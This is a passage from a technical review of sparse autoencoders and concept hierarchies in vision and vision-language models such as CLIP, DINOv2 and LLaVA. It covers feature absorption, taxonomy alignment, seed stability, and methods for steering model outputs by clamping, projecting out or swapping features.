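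The main trends were similar for CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4. Grandien and colleagues conclude that SAE training limits the quality of the hierarchy more than the embeddings do. This fits the earlier finding that absorption can occur even when the embeddings represent the hierarchy perfectly. The encoder still influences which concepts are grouped together, as the "pool" example shows.

### Comparing features with ImageNet

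A known taxonomy gives a more direct test of what a feature represents. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one SAE on each of the 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model. For each feature, they listed the set C of ImageNet classes on which it was active and found the lowest common hypernym h, the most specific WordNet concept that includes them all. They then calculated two quantities:

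height(C) = average number of steps from the classes in C up to h

coverage(C) = number of classes in C / number of ImageNet classes below h

A feature's height measures how general it is, and its coverage measures how completely it represents the concept. One feature at layer 24 was active on seven bird species and had a coverage of 0.119, which implies that ImageNet has 59 bird classes. Most other features at that layer responded either to a single class or to many unrelated ones.

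Ninety features at layer 36 responded to more than one class and had a coverage of exactly 1. They represented groups such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks with rays. Olson and colleagues' results show that early layers align less well with the taxonomy than later layers, although they write the opposite in their discussion. In the early layers, the vector they studied contained almost no information about the image.

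Chance is unlikely to explain these 90 features. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, and WordNet has fewer than 400 categories above them, so two random classes would form a complete category less than 0.1% of the time. But the 90 are under 1% of the SAE's 12,288 features, and complete coverage is easiest for small groups, such as the orcas and grey whales that the whale feature responded to. Sharks and rays also look alike, so visual similarity could produce many of the same groups without a taxonomy.

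Coverage is also very sensitive to exceptions. If a feature responds to all 59 bird classes and one class of bus, its lowest common hypernym might be a concept near the root with nearly all 1,000 classes below it. The bus class would then lower the feature's coverage from 1 to about 0.06. There could thus be more useful bird, dog or vehicle features than there are with complete coverage.

This method tests features one at a time. A whale feature with complete coverage is a good candidate for a parent, but the SAE may have no separate features for orcas and grey whales, or those features may absorb part of the whale feature.

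### The iNaturalist comparison

Pach and colleagues tried to match levels of an SAE to levels of a taxonomy. In the first version of their paper, they trained a Matryoshka SAE on CLIP embeddings of photographs from iNaturalist, a dataset of species. They gave it nested dictionaries of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 features to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. For each feature, they took the 16 images that activated it most and found the lowest level of the taxonomy at which each pair of images shared a group.

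| Part of the dictionary | Intended rank | Average depth of the shared group | Average monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kingdom | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Phylum | 2.92 | 0.68 |
| 3 | Class | 3.85 | 0.70 |
| 4 | Order | 3.86 | 0.73 |
| 5 | Family | 4.06 | 0.74 |

On this scale, a depth of 1 means that two species share only a kingdom, and a depth of 5 means that they share a family. The last part of the dictionary is the most specific, but depth does not rise steadily, because the three features meant for kingdoms are more specific than those meant for phyla. Their depth is 3.33, between class and order, while the expected value is 1. The least and most specific parts differ by only 1.14 ranks.

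Judging a feature by its 16 top images may make general features look too specific. A feature for animals could be most active on 16 photographs of butterflies and still respond to fish and birds. A fairer test would sample images from the feature's whole range of activations. The comparison also needs a baseline, such as an SAE without nested dictionaries, to show whether nesting produced this weak trend.

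The first version of the paper presented good alignment with the iNaturalist taxonomy as one of its main results. The published version doesn't mention this alignment in the abstract or main text, although its appendix has a section on Matryoshka hierarchies. The first version's figures support only a slight tendency for later features to be more specific.

### Features that cover only pieces of an object

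A hierarchy also depends on features that represent whole concepts. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, found that SAEs trained on image patches often divide one object or region among several features. For example, a feature for grass may be active on some patches of a lawn but not on others.

Different patches of the same dog activate different features, so this is not feature splitting into breeds. The researchers argue that the training objective permits this because it treats every patch separately. Shuffling an image's patches would not change the loss, so training does not push an SAE to explain neighbouring patches with similar features. In DINOv2, however, neighbouring patches carry more information about each other than random patches from the same photograph do.

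Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, divides the features' activations on patch i into a smooth part s_i, which it estimates from neighbouring patches, and a local part r_i for edges and small details. In addition to the usual terms for reconstruction and sparsity, the loss includes

(μ/2) [ Σ_ij w_ij (‖s_i − s_j‖² − ‖r_i − r_j‖²) + κ Σ_i ‖r_i‖² ]

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring patches. It pushes their smooth parts to be similar and their local parts to differ, and the κ term keeps the local parts from growing without limit.

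Mencattini and colleagues tested this on DINOv2 activations for ADE20K, a dataset in which people have marked the objects and regions. For each class, they took the single feature that best detected it and divided its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by that of a trained linear probe. Spatial-SAE raised this ratio from 57.5% to 65.4% for TopK and also improved the results for the other three designs they tested, but its reconstructions lost fine detail. On artificial data with known concepts, it recovered the concepts better than an ordinary SAE in 96% of comparisons on average.

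Fragmentation could remove valid links from a graph based on patches. Suppose a corgi feature is active on 40 patches and the dog feature is inactive on ten of them. If all activations are equally strong, the dog feature covers only 75% of the corgi patches, so a threshold of 90% rejects the link. This problem can affect graphs such as the one for Gemma-4, but not those for CLIP and DINOv2 that use a single embedding per image.

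Spatial-SAE doesn't itself separate general concepts from specific ones. A dog feature and a corgi feature should cover the same patches of a corgi, so agreement between neighbouring patches is no reason to keep both features. Mencattini and colleagues did not measure parent-child relations between features, so it is unclear whether smoother features would produce a better hierarchy.

### Does a feature return after retraining?

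If a feature belongs to the model rather than to one SAE, a second SAE trained from another random seed should contain a feature that does the same thing. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this by removing features. He first paired the features of two SAEs so that their directions matched as closely as possible overall. He then subtracted a feature's contribution from every patch, ran the rest of the encoder and recorded the change δ in its output. Removing the matched feature instead gives a change δ'. The pair passes if

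Σ‖δ' − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

where the sums run over a set of images. A matched feature that causes the same change at half the size just passes.

Li trained five SAEs for each setting and sampled 128 features from each. With four possible partners per feature, this gives 2,560 pairs.

| Encoder and layer | Features in the SAE | Pairs that pass | Features that pass with all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
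| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,038 (41%) | not measured |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 of 640 |

No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among a sample of trained features. The reproducible features therefore reflect real regularities of the encoder, but they are a minority in three of the four settings.

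Two features with similar directions can still fail the test, because they can add the same direction to different patches. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with the most similar weights failed. Feature splitting explains few of the failures. When Li replaced the matched feature with a weighted combination of all features in the second SAE, the number of passing pairs in the last row rose only from 1,790 to 1,852.

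Halving the dictionary at layer 11 of DINOv2 raised the share of passing pairs from 41% to 70%. This complicates finding concept hierarchies, because a smaller dictionary has less room for specific concepts. But Li trained each SAE on only 4,000 images, so large dictionaries might become more stable with more data.

### Stable statistics, unstable features

Grandien and colleagues conclude that the learned structures are not sensitive to training, because their graphs barely vary with the seed. Across three seeds, the number of features in the CLIP graph has a standard deviation of about 2% for TopK and 0.6% for nested sparsity.

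Their result and Li's can both be true, because totals can stay the same even when individual features change. Suppose one SAE links dog to corgi and bird to owl, while another links dog to poodle and bird to heron. Both graphs have four features, two links and two levels, but they share no links. With thousands of features, such differences largely cancel out in the totals and average scores. The stable statistics show that an SAE's design determines the general shape of its graph, but not that the same concepts and links would reappear in another SAE.

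A link between two features should be harder to reproduce than a single feature because both features have to reappear. If features reappeared independently at the rates Li measured for matched pairs, a link would reappear about 1% of the time at the lowest feature rate, 17% at a feature rate of 41%, and 49% at the highest. A path through three levels would reappear at most 34% of the time.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for the CLIP graphs, because features do not reappear independently of one another in a second SAE, and Grandien and colleagues exclude any that are active on fewer than 20 of the 500,000 images. Papadimitriou and colleagues' results for SigLIP2 also suggest that heavily used features are much more stable than rare ones. Parents are usually used more than their children, so the top of a graph may reappear more reliably than the specific concepts below it. To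 test this, researchers would have to match the features of two SAEs and count how many links appear in both graphs.

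## How does steering change what a vision-language model says?

Researchers have changed activations in VLMs to make them call a red rose blue, leave a laptop out of a description and write about pencils when the picture was blank. How well this works depends on where they intervene, where the steering direction comes from and how strongly they apply it. Most experiments measure whether the new concept appears in the answer, and only a few check whether everything else stays the same. All the experiments treat each concept separately, without using its parents or children in the hierarchy.

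### Where to intervene

The final embedding, which CLIP compares with captions, is the last place to change CLIP's representation of a picture. No later layer can distort a change made there, but the change does not affect LLaVA-1.5, which uses the output of an earlier CLIP layer.

A change in one of the vision encoder's layers passes through the encoder's remaining layers, which may weaken it or spread it to other patches. The language model then receives an altered representation of the image.

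The language model's layers contain vectors for the image patches and for the words of the prompt. Steering can change the vectors at the image positions, the text positions or both. These vectors also carry information about the question and the answer so far, so changing them may affect more than how the model represents the picture.

### Where the direction comes from

Researchers can compute the difference between mean activations at any layer for inputs with and without a concept, but they need suitable examples for each concept.

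You can get a direction for "dog" without any photographs by subtracting the text embedding of "a photo" from that of "a photo of a dog". The subtraction also removes much of what all text embeddings have in common, including the offset that separates them from image embeddings (the modality gap). But this direction exists only in the final space shared by text and images. In the CLIP model that LLaVA-1.5 uses, the direction has 768 numbers and the patch vectors have 1,024, so it can't be added to them directly.

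An SAE feature comes with a direction for one layer, but the dictionary may lack the concept someone wants to steer.

### Adding, clamping, removing and swapping

Let v be a direction of length 1. Adding it with strength α changes every activation by the same amount, whether or not the concept is already there. Clamping sets the amount of the concept to a fixed value:

h' = h + (α − h · v) v

For an SAE feature, the feature's activation takes the place of h · v. Projecting out removes the concept completely:

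h' = h − (h · v) v

Swapping removes concept A and puts in the same amount of concept B:

h' = h − (h · v_A) v_A + (h · v_A) v_B

Interpolation moves the whole activation part of the way towards a target point μ:

h' = (1 − α) h + α μ

The table applies these operations to two invented patches. The three coordinates stand for red, blue and everything else.

| Operation | Red petal | Bluish background |
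|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0, 4) | (0, 1, 4) |
| Add 3 of blue | (3, 3, 4) | (0, 4, 4) |
| Clamp blue to 3 | (3, 3, 4) | (0, 3, 4) |
| Project out red | (0, 0, 4) | (0, 1, 4) |
| Swap red for blue | (0, 3, 4) | (0, 1, 4) |
| Move halfway to (0, 4, 2) | (1.5, 2, 3) | (0, 2.5, 3) |

Only the swap both turns the petal blue and leaves the background unchanged. Adding and clamping make both patches blue without removing the red. Interpolation also changes the third coordinate, so it loses some of the picture's other content.

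If the two directions overlap, the swap doesn't remove all of A. The amount left is (h · v_A) cos(v_A, v_B). If red and orange had a cosine of 0.5, half of the red would remain after a swap to orange.

### One feature in LLaVA's encoder

LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote the pencil poem in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* after Pach and colleagues clamped one sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature on every image patch. They trained the SAE, a Matryoshka design with nested dictionaries, on patch vectors from layer 22 of CLIP's encoder and left LLaVA's weights unchanged.

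Negative steering values can also remove objects from LLaVA's descriptions. One photograph showed a cutting board with knives and strawberries. As the knife feature's value decreased, LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and then stopped mentioning them, but it still described the board and the strawberries. In a photograph of a desk, LLaVA similarly described a laptop as a computer monitor before it stopped mentioning it, but it still mentioned the pencil holder.

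To measure the effect over many features, Pach and colleagues asked LLaVA to name, in exactly one word, what an image showed. They clamped one feature at a time to 100, then used CLIP to compare the answer with the 16 images that activate the feature most strongly. They steered 1,000 features on a white image in one test and ten features on 1,000 ImageNet photographs in the other.

| Input | Similarity without steering | Similarity with steering |
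|---|---|---|
| White image, 1,000 features | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 10 features | 0.211 | 0.263 |

The averages for correct and random class names, 0.283 and 0.185, serve as upper and lower bounds. Steering raises the average from 0.212 to 0.259. The paper reports an improvement of about 22% "when considering the range" between the bounds, but 22% is the increase relative to the unsteered average. The increase is 48% of the range and about two thirds of the gap between the unsteered average and the average for correct class names.

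That is a substantial effect for features nobody had selected by meaning. But the test has no control with random directions, and one-word answers can't show whether steering would leave the rest of a description intact. The choice of features also limits the result. Both tests took features from the start of the SAE's list of 65,536, so they probably used only the smallest nested dictionary, which is the first 4,096 features with the paper's usual settings. Training encourages these features to be broad.

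### How many features can steer CLIP?

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured steering in CLIP itself. They clamped an SAE feature on all patches and let CLIP compare the resulting image embedding with 5,000 words. If P_w is the probability of word w before steering and P̃_w its probability afterwards, a feature's steerability is

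S = average over images of Σ_w (P̃_w − P_w)²

If steering moves almost all the probability, in equal shares, to n words that had little before, each word contributes about 1/n² to S, so S is about 1/n. S is close to 1 for a feature that always leads to "dragon" and close to 0 for one that spreads its effect over hundreds of words.

Joseph and colleagues counted a feature as steerable if S was above 0.10, which corresponds to about ten equally likely words. In the last layer of CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features were steerable at a strength of 150. About 100 of those moved all the probability to a single word. The researchers report that 10–15% of features in the deeper layers are usually steerable, as is a similar share of CLIP's original neurons.

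The SAE's advantage is its size. Steering could reach about 50 of the 5,000 words using a quarter of the layer's neurons (192 of 768), and about 550 using a quarter of the SAE's features (12,288 of 49,152). The SAE reached 11 times as many words but had 64 times as many candidates, so a single feature was no more likely than a single neuron to provide a new word.

Steerability also doesn't measure whether the effect fits the feature's meaning. A feature that always led to "carrot" and "organization" in equal shares would score about 0.5, as would one that led to "dog" and "puppy". Because CLIP writes no text, these results don't show how many features would change LLaVA's answers.

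### Suppressing hair colour and written words

Joseph and colleagues then tested whether removing features could make CLIP's classifications more reliable. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, CLIP's judgement of gender depends partly on whether a person is blond. For each layer, they selected features that were more active on blond people than on others and set them to zero. They did the same with background features in Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds.

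They report the accuracy for the worst group, meaning the combination of class and misleading attribute that CLIP classifies least well.

| Task | Worst group before | Best result | Layer, counted from 0 to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.78% | 81.11% | 7 and 8 |
| Waterbirds | 22.43% | 24.61% | 2 |

Overall accuracy also rose slightly. Removing CLIP's original neurons in the same way helped the worst group in only one of twelve layers for CelebA and in none for Waterbirds. This supports the claim that SAE features separate a misleading attribute from the rest of the picture better than neurons do.

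According to the paper's abstract, the middle layers give the best results, but the evidence is weak. Layer 2 is an early layer. In CelebA, the worst group's reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/180, so the group probably has 180 portraits. The improvement from 77.78% to 81.11% would then be six portraits, and layer 7 would beat layer 4 by two. Each layer's result also comes from the best of several SAEs, which makes such small differences even less reliable. When the researchers accepted a loss of up to 4% in the other groups, the worst group reached 86.67% at layer 9 for CelebA and 36.6% at layer 5 for Waterbirds. They suggest that spread-out attributes such as backgrounds are easier to isolate in earlier layers, and local ones such as hair in later layers.

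Steering's clearest practical benefit was in defending against typographic attacks. If someone writes "tiger" on a picture of another object, CLIP may classify the object as a tiger. Joseph and colleagues zeroed out 495 last-layer features that respond to writing and compared the result with Defense-Prefix, which adds a trained token before the class name.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska et al. |
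|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| SAE features set to zero | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

The columns are three test sets of attacked images. Suppression alone is about as good as the trained defence on two of them and worse on the third. The combination is at least as good as either method on all three. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 percentage points. These 495 features make up 1% of the dictionary, so the defence needs many features for a concept that people would simply call "writing".

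### Replacing one concept with another

In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested the swap on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They applied it to the 256 image vectors that enter the language model, just after the projection that follows the vision encoder. The size of the change depends on how much of A each vector contains, so nobody has to choose a strength.

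The researchers first needed directions for six colours. Their centroid-based method, a kind of difference of means, averages the vectors from artificial images of a single coloured shape and subtracts the overall average. Another method trains a probe to detect a colour among many shapes and uses the direction the probe learns. A third, the PCA probe, keeps only the part of each probe direction that lies in the subspace where the probes for different concepts vary most.

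They tested the directions on 60 real photographs, ten for each colour. After confirming that a model named the object's colour correctly, they swapped this colour for each of the other five and asked again. This made 300 swaps, and a swap succeeded if the model named the new colour.

| Model | Centroid | PCA probe | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 84.7% | 32.2% | 3.7% |
| InternVL | 88.4% | 92.0% | 61.1% |
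| Gemma | 95.7% | 16.3% | 3.7% |

The probes detected colours in new artificial images with at least 99.6% accuracy, but swapping colours along their directions almost never worked in Qwen and Gemma. A probe for red needs only some signal that separates red from other colours, and that signal may be a small part of what the language model uses to answer. The comparison between probes and centroids is not perfectly controlled, because the probes were trained on crowded images and the centroids came from images with one shape.

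The centroids came from a single shade of each colour on a plain background, but they worked on photographs with varied lighting. This is good evidence that they capture something general about colour. However, the question was only about the object's colour, so the success rate does not measure whether the swap changed anything else.

A second experiment did check this, using artificial images. Savietto and colleagues computed directions for 36 combinations of colour and shape and used them to swap one combination for another, such as a red square for a blue triangle. A swap succeeded if the model reported the triangle, stopped reporting the square and still reported a third object. Steering with centroids succeeded in 78.1% of cases for Qwen and 75.3% for Gemma, but only 35.9% for InternVL, where the PCA probe reached 46.8%. Raw probes succeeded in at most 2% of cases.

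Swapping shapes in real photographs was much harder. Centroids succeeded in 19.7% of cases for Qwen, 1.1% for InternVL and 25.8% for Gemma. In Qwen, 86% of the swaps away from a star succeeded, compared with 1% of those away from a square. The researchers point out that being a square differs from having a square shape, as a road sign or a window does, and that artificial squares may capture only the first. Directions for kinds of objects could have the same problem, since dogs in photographs vary at least as much as square windows do.

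### Steering inside the language model

Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, added directions in the language model's layers instead. For each concept, they averaged the difference in the last token's activation across 100 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without. They added this vector with a strength of 1 and checked whether the model named the concept. They tested six models from the Qwen, Gemma and LLaVA families, using 5,000 test samples.

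| Kind of concept | Examples | Average success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | cat, apple | 58.7% | 39.5–64.7% |
| Visual style | cartoon, Picasso | 25.7% | 11.8–56.2% |
| Emotion | happiness, disgust | 75.4% | 55.6–90.0% |
| Abstract concept | justice, danger | 25.3% | 16.0–36.0% |

Each figure is the success rate at the best layer, so a user who picked a layer without testing would usually do worse. The choice matters most for entities, because only a few layers worked well for them. Steering worked best in the middle layers for emotions and near the last layer for abstract concepts.

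The table does not show that parent concepts are harder to steer than their children, because "abstract" here does not mean higher in a concept hierarchy. Animal is more general than cat, but both are entities in this experiment.

Subtracting the direction made the models mention an entity much less often, especially in the deeper layers, but the paper's measure of how strongly the model favours the entity's name rose sharply. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model compensates by retrieving the missing concept from the image through cross-attention, a separate channel between image and text. However, Savietto and colleagues describe the Qwen and Gemma models as placing image vectors directly among the word vectors, with no such channel. If the subtraction changes only the last token, as the notation suggests, the image positions still contain the concept and later layers can copy it from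 there. Neither explanation accounts for why the models still mention the entity less often.

Steering can also change a description without changing the reasoning that should follow from it. Deng and colleagues computed a direction for auxiliary lines, the extra lines people draw to solve geometry problems. Adding it raised the scores of words such as "parallel" but not words such as "connect" and "extend". The best of the three models they tested on geometry problems gained only 1.6% in accuracy.

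### Strength and damage

Stronger steering should make the concept more prominent, but beyond some point it also damages the text. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, raising the strength from 0.1 to 1 helped. At 5, success remained high in the middle layers but fell sharply in the last ones. The text kept getting closer in meaning to the target even where success fell, so a similarity score alone would not have revealed the damage.

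In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) measured the same trade-off in a model they had built to be easy to steer. They trained a version of CLIP whose final embedding has 55,296 numbers, all zero or positive. Fewer than 1% are active for a typical image, so each number can serve as a feature without a separate SAE. The sparser of their two large models had the same average zero-shot accuracy (75.1%) as an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison, but was worse at matching images with captions. They then used a small adapter to feed its sparse representation to the language model Llama 3.1 8B.

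The researchers used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and asked the model to name the main subject of each in a short answer. For each image, they set the K features most associated with the correct label to zero and raised the K features most associated with another, randomly chosen label to a chosen strength. They measured how similar the answer was in meaning to each of the two labels and how often the answer was abnormally long, which they treated as a sign of corruption.

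Changing more features and using a higher strength moved the answers further from the correct label and closer to the new one. At high strengths, though, corruption rose sharply with the number of features. Qin and colleagues recommend a strength of 2 with only one or two features. With these settings, they changed "dog" to "cat" in a description.

This measure probably underestimates the damage. A short, fluent answer that names neither the old nor the new subject would not count as corrupted. Because the question is only about the main subject, the test also cannot detect unwanted changes to the background or other objects.

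### Local clusters and global directions

Adding a vector assumes that the same direction means the same thing everywhere in the activation space. Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, dropped this assumption. They divided the activations of a language model layer into 8,192 overlapping clusters. Each cluster k has a centre μ_k and ten directions along which its members mainly vary:

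x = μ_k + W_k z + noise

Here W_k contains the ten directions, and z is an activation's position along them. To steer, the researchers interpolated the activation towards the centre of a cluster while the model processed the prompt. They used three layers in each of two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B.

For every layer, they chose 100 clusters, half mostly image patches and half mostly text, and had another model label each cluster from its most typical members. The steered model then completed a neutral prompt, such as "I think that". When they steered image positions, the prompt also included a plain grey image. A language model rated eight answers per setting from 0 to 2 for both fluency and how well they expressed the concept. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two averages, so answers that repeated the concept without making sense scored close to 0.

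Cluster centres beat two kinds of global direction in most conditions. One was a difference of means and the other came from VL-SAE, a sparse autoencoder with one set of concepts for images and text. In LLaVA's layer 8, steering image positions towards image clusters scored 1.307, compared with 0.094 for the difference of means and 0.227 for VL-SAE. In a separate test, people rated 80 outputs, 20 for each method:

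| Method | Median, both models | LLaVA | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster centres | 1.64 | 1.81 | 1.43 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 1.43 | 1.84 | 0.91 |
| VL-SAE | 0.31 | – | – |
| Difference of means | 0.30 | – | – |

For LLaVA, simply asking for the concept worked about as well as the best steering method.

The comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of global directions. Kachko and colleagues computed the difference of means from sentences alone, even for steering image positions. Deng and colleagues computed directions from pairs of images, and these made models name entities more than half the time, although their experiment used different models and a different measure. VL-SAE also had to steer towards its own concepts rather than the ones that defined the clusters. The automatic scores use the best steering strength for each concept, so they show what each method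 can achieve after tuning.

This test also favours interpolation more than an editing task would. At the highest strength, 0.8, interpolation keeps only a fifth of the original activation and moves all the steered positions towards the same point. With a grey image and an open prompt, there is hardly anything to preserve. But if someone wanted to replace the dog in an image of a dog on a beach, the same operation would also remove most of the beach.

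### When a direction from text works on images

People usually have a word for the concept they want to change, so it would be convenient to find its direction through text and apply it to images. The single-modality features that Papadimitriou and colleagues found in ordinary SAEs make this difficult. They measure a feature's preference with a modality score:

score = average activation on images / (average activation on images + average activation on text)

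A score near 1 means the feature responds to images, a score near 0 means it responds to text, and ½ means it responds equally to both.

A feature can respond to one modality and still have a direction that is useful for the other. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that many of these directions are almost at right angles to the subspace that separates images from text. A feature for the word "dog" may therefore mostly carry information about dogs and only a little about being text. To find the corresponding image feature, they compute a bridge score for image feature i and text feature j:

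B_ij = (average of z_i for an image × z_j for its caption) × cos(d_i, d_j)

The bridge score is high if the two features are often active on matching pairs and also have similar directions. Suppose an image feature for dogs has an average product of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.4 with the text feature for "dog", but an average product of 0.3 and a cosine of 0.05 with the text feature for "grass". Multiplying the two values gives bridge scores of 0.2 for "dog" and 0.015 for "grass", so "dog" is the better match even though grass often appears in the same pictures.

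Single-modality features also affect insertion and suppression differently. If the text feature for "dog" doesn't activate on photographs, clamping it to 10 still adds ten times its direction, which may insert the concept, but setting it to zero does nothing because it is already zero. To suppress "dog" when the input is a photograph, a user has to use the matching image feature or project out the text feature's direction.

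Qin and colleagues avoid the problem through training. Because the numbers in a Sparse CLIP embedding are never negative, an image and its caption have a similarity above zero only if they share active features. The contrastive loss therefore forces the two encoders to use the same features, whereas an SAE only has to reconstruct each embedding. Most Sparse CLIP features respond to both modalities, as most already did after 1% of training. In the ImageNet experiment, the researchers chose features by entering labels into the text encoder, then changed those features in the image representation.

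The words and images that activate a feature do not always match exactly. One feature responds to pictures of British currency, buildings and food, but the words that activate it most are mainly names of cities. Someone who found this feature by looking up a city and then strengthened it might get a description that mentions banknotes.

In the language model's layers, steering can transfer between images and text even when the two occupy separate regions. At layer 8 of LLaVA, Kachko and colleagues found no cluster with a substantial share of both modalities, yet moving image positions towards text clusters scored 1.244, almost as high as moving them towards image clusters. Moving text positions towards image clusters scored 0.921. Later layers can combine information from all positions, so they may be able to use a concept even when it is encoded in the form typical of the other modality.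 CLIP's final embedding has no later layers, so transfer there depends on how well the directions for images and text already match.

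## What happens when steering moves up, down or across the hierarchy?

A concept hierarchy could allow more precise edits than adding or removing one concept at a time. Someone could turn a corgi into a generic dog (up), a dog into a corgi (down) or a dog into a cat (across), or remove dogs of every breed. Grandien and colleagues and Wittenmayer and colleagues both give better steering as a reason to look for hierarchies. However, researchers do not appear to have published an experiment that deliberately moves a concept between levels of a VLM's hierarchy and measures what else changes, so the benefit of a hierarchy for steering is still a hypothesis.

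### The moves as vector arithmetic

The earlier four-dimensional example shows what each move should do. Animal is (2, 0, 0, 0), dog is (2, 1, 0, 0), cat is (2, −1, 0, 0) and corgi is (2, 1, 1, 0).

| Move | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up, from corgi | subtract corgi − dog = (0, 0, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0, 0), dog |
| Down, from dog | add corgi − dog | (2, 1, 1, 0), corgi |
| Across, from dog | add cat − dog = (0, −2, 0, 0) | (2, −1, 0, 0), cat |
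| Across, from corgi | add cat − dog | (2, −1, 1, 0), a cat with leftover corgi detail |
| Removal, from corgi | subtract dog = (2, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0), corgi detail without an animal |

The first row is not evidence of a hierarchy, because corgi − (corgi − dog) equals dog for any two vectors. We could turn a teapot into a dog in the same way. The geometry matters when the edit doesn't fit the picture exactly. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal expect a real image embedding to contain each difference vector in a slightly different amount:

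x ≈ α_1 v_animal + α_2 (v_dog − v_animal) + α_3 (v_corgi − v_dog)

If a photograph shows a corgi from behind, α_3 might be only 0.6, which gives (2, 1, 0.6, 0). Subtracting the whole difference vector then removes too much corgi detail and leaves (2, 1, −0.4, 0). The dot products with animal and dog don't change, because the difference vector is orthogonal to both. If it were not orthogonal to dog, subtracting too much would also change how strongly the embedding represents a dog. Projecting out the difference vector instead removes only the 0.6 that is present.

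To move down the hierarchy, the user has to choose a child concept, and the picture may already contain a different child of the same parent. Adding corgi detail to a labrador produces a mixture of the two breeds, so the user first has to move up from labrador to dog before adding the corgi detail.

### Leftovers when moving across

The result in the fourth row still has some corgi detail. Its cosine is 0.913 with cat, 0.667 with corgi and 0.548 with dog, so if we checked only the nearest concept, we would count the edit as a complete success and miss the corgi detail. Subtracting corgi − dog before adding cat − dog removes it.

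These two steps add up to cat − corgi, which can be computed without a hierarchy. The hierarchy helps when the user doesn't know the breed, because they could project out the difference vectors of all the breeds below dog, then add cat − dog.

The swap that Savietto and colleagues used for colours and shapes also leaves the corgi detail in place if we apply it with the full dog and cat vectors. It also changes other animals, because the dog vector includes the animal component. For example, it would turn (2, 0, 0, 0), an animal of no particular kind, into (2, −1.6, 0, 0), which has more cat detail than the cat vector.

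Replacing only the difference vector dog − animal with cat − animal leaves that unspecified animal unchanged. But in the example it would also turn cats into dogs, because the two difference vectors point in opposite directions, so a cat has a negative amount of dog − animal. The edit should apply only where that amount is positive.

### What removing a branch could mean

A user who asks to "remove dogs" may want the description to mention an animal without revealing its kind, or to mention no animal at all. Subtracting corgi − animal, which is (0, 1, 1, 0), does the first, and subtracting the whole corgi vector does the second. Subtracting the dog vector does neither, because it erases the animal and keeps the corgi detail.

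Other animals in the picture make removal harder. Suppose a single embedding represents a corgi and a cat as the sum of their vectors, (4, 0, 1, 0). The dog and cat details cancel out, so the sum has no component along dog − animal to remove. Editing the vectors of individual patches can avoid this if the two animals occupy different patches.

### How absorption changes the moves

With an SAE, users change features instead of concept vectors. The table shows four edits to the three dictionaries from the earlier absorption example, where a corgi photograph has the embedding d_dog + d_corgi. In the dictionary with separate features, the corgi feature supplies none of d_dog. It supplies three quarters of d_dog with soft absorption and all of it with hard absorption.

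| Edit to the corgi photograph | Separate features | Soft absorption | Hard absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the dog feature to zero | d_corgi | 0.75 d_dog + d_corgi | d_dog + d_corgi |
| Set the corgi feature to zero | d_dog | 0.25 d_dog | 0 |
| Set both to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set the corgi feature to zero and the dog feature to 1 | d_dog | d_dog | d_dog |

Under hard absorption, suppressing the dog feature removes other dogs but has no effect on corgis. Users therefore also have to find and suppress the features for all the breeds. They have to do this even without absorption, because otherwise the corgi detail remains.

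Setting the corgi feature to zero moves up from corgi to dog if the two features are separate. Under hard absorption, it also removes the dog concept, so the user also has to set the dog feature to its normal value for other dogs.

These results follow from arithmetic, and nobody appears to have measured how often absorption spoils steering in VLMs. But absorption is a realistic risk, since Grandien and colleagues found soft absorption in every SAE design that produced a graph.

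Finding the descendants is also difficult. A co-activation graph can miss a corgi feature that stops the dog feature from activating. Comparing directions would find it, because its direction has a cosine of 0.71 with d_dog. When the features are separate, the cosine is 0 and only co-activation reveals the link, so a search for every descendant should use both methods.

The specific features may also be missing altogether. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, uses "absorption" for the case in which a parent and its children collapse into one shared direction. Suppose k children are active at once, each differs from the shared direction by a detail of size α, and every active feature costs λ. Separate features for the children cost λk. One shared feature costs only λ but leaves an error of α²k, so it is cheaper if

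λ > α²k / (k − 1)

A dictionary that has collapsed in this way can suppress the whole family, but it has no corgi feature to remove or add.

### Adding a child together with its parents

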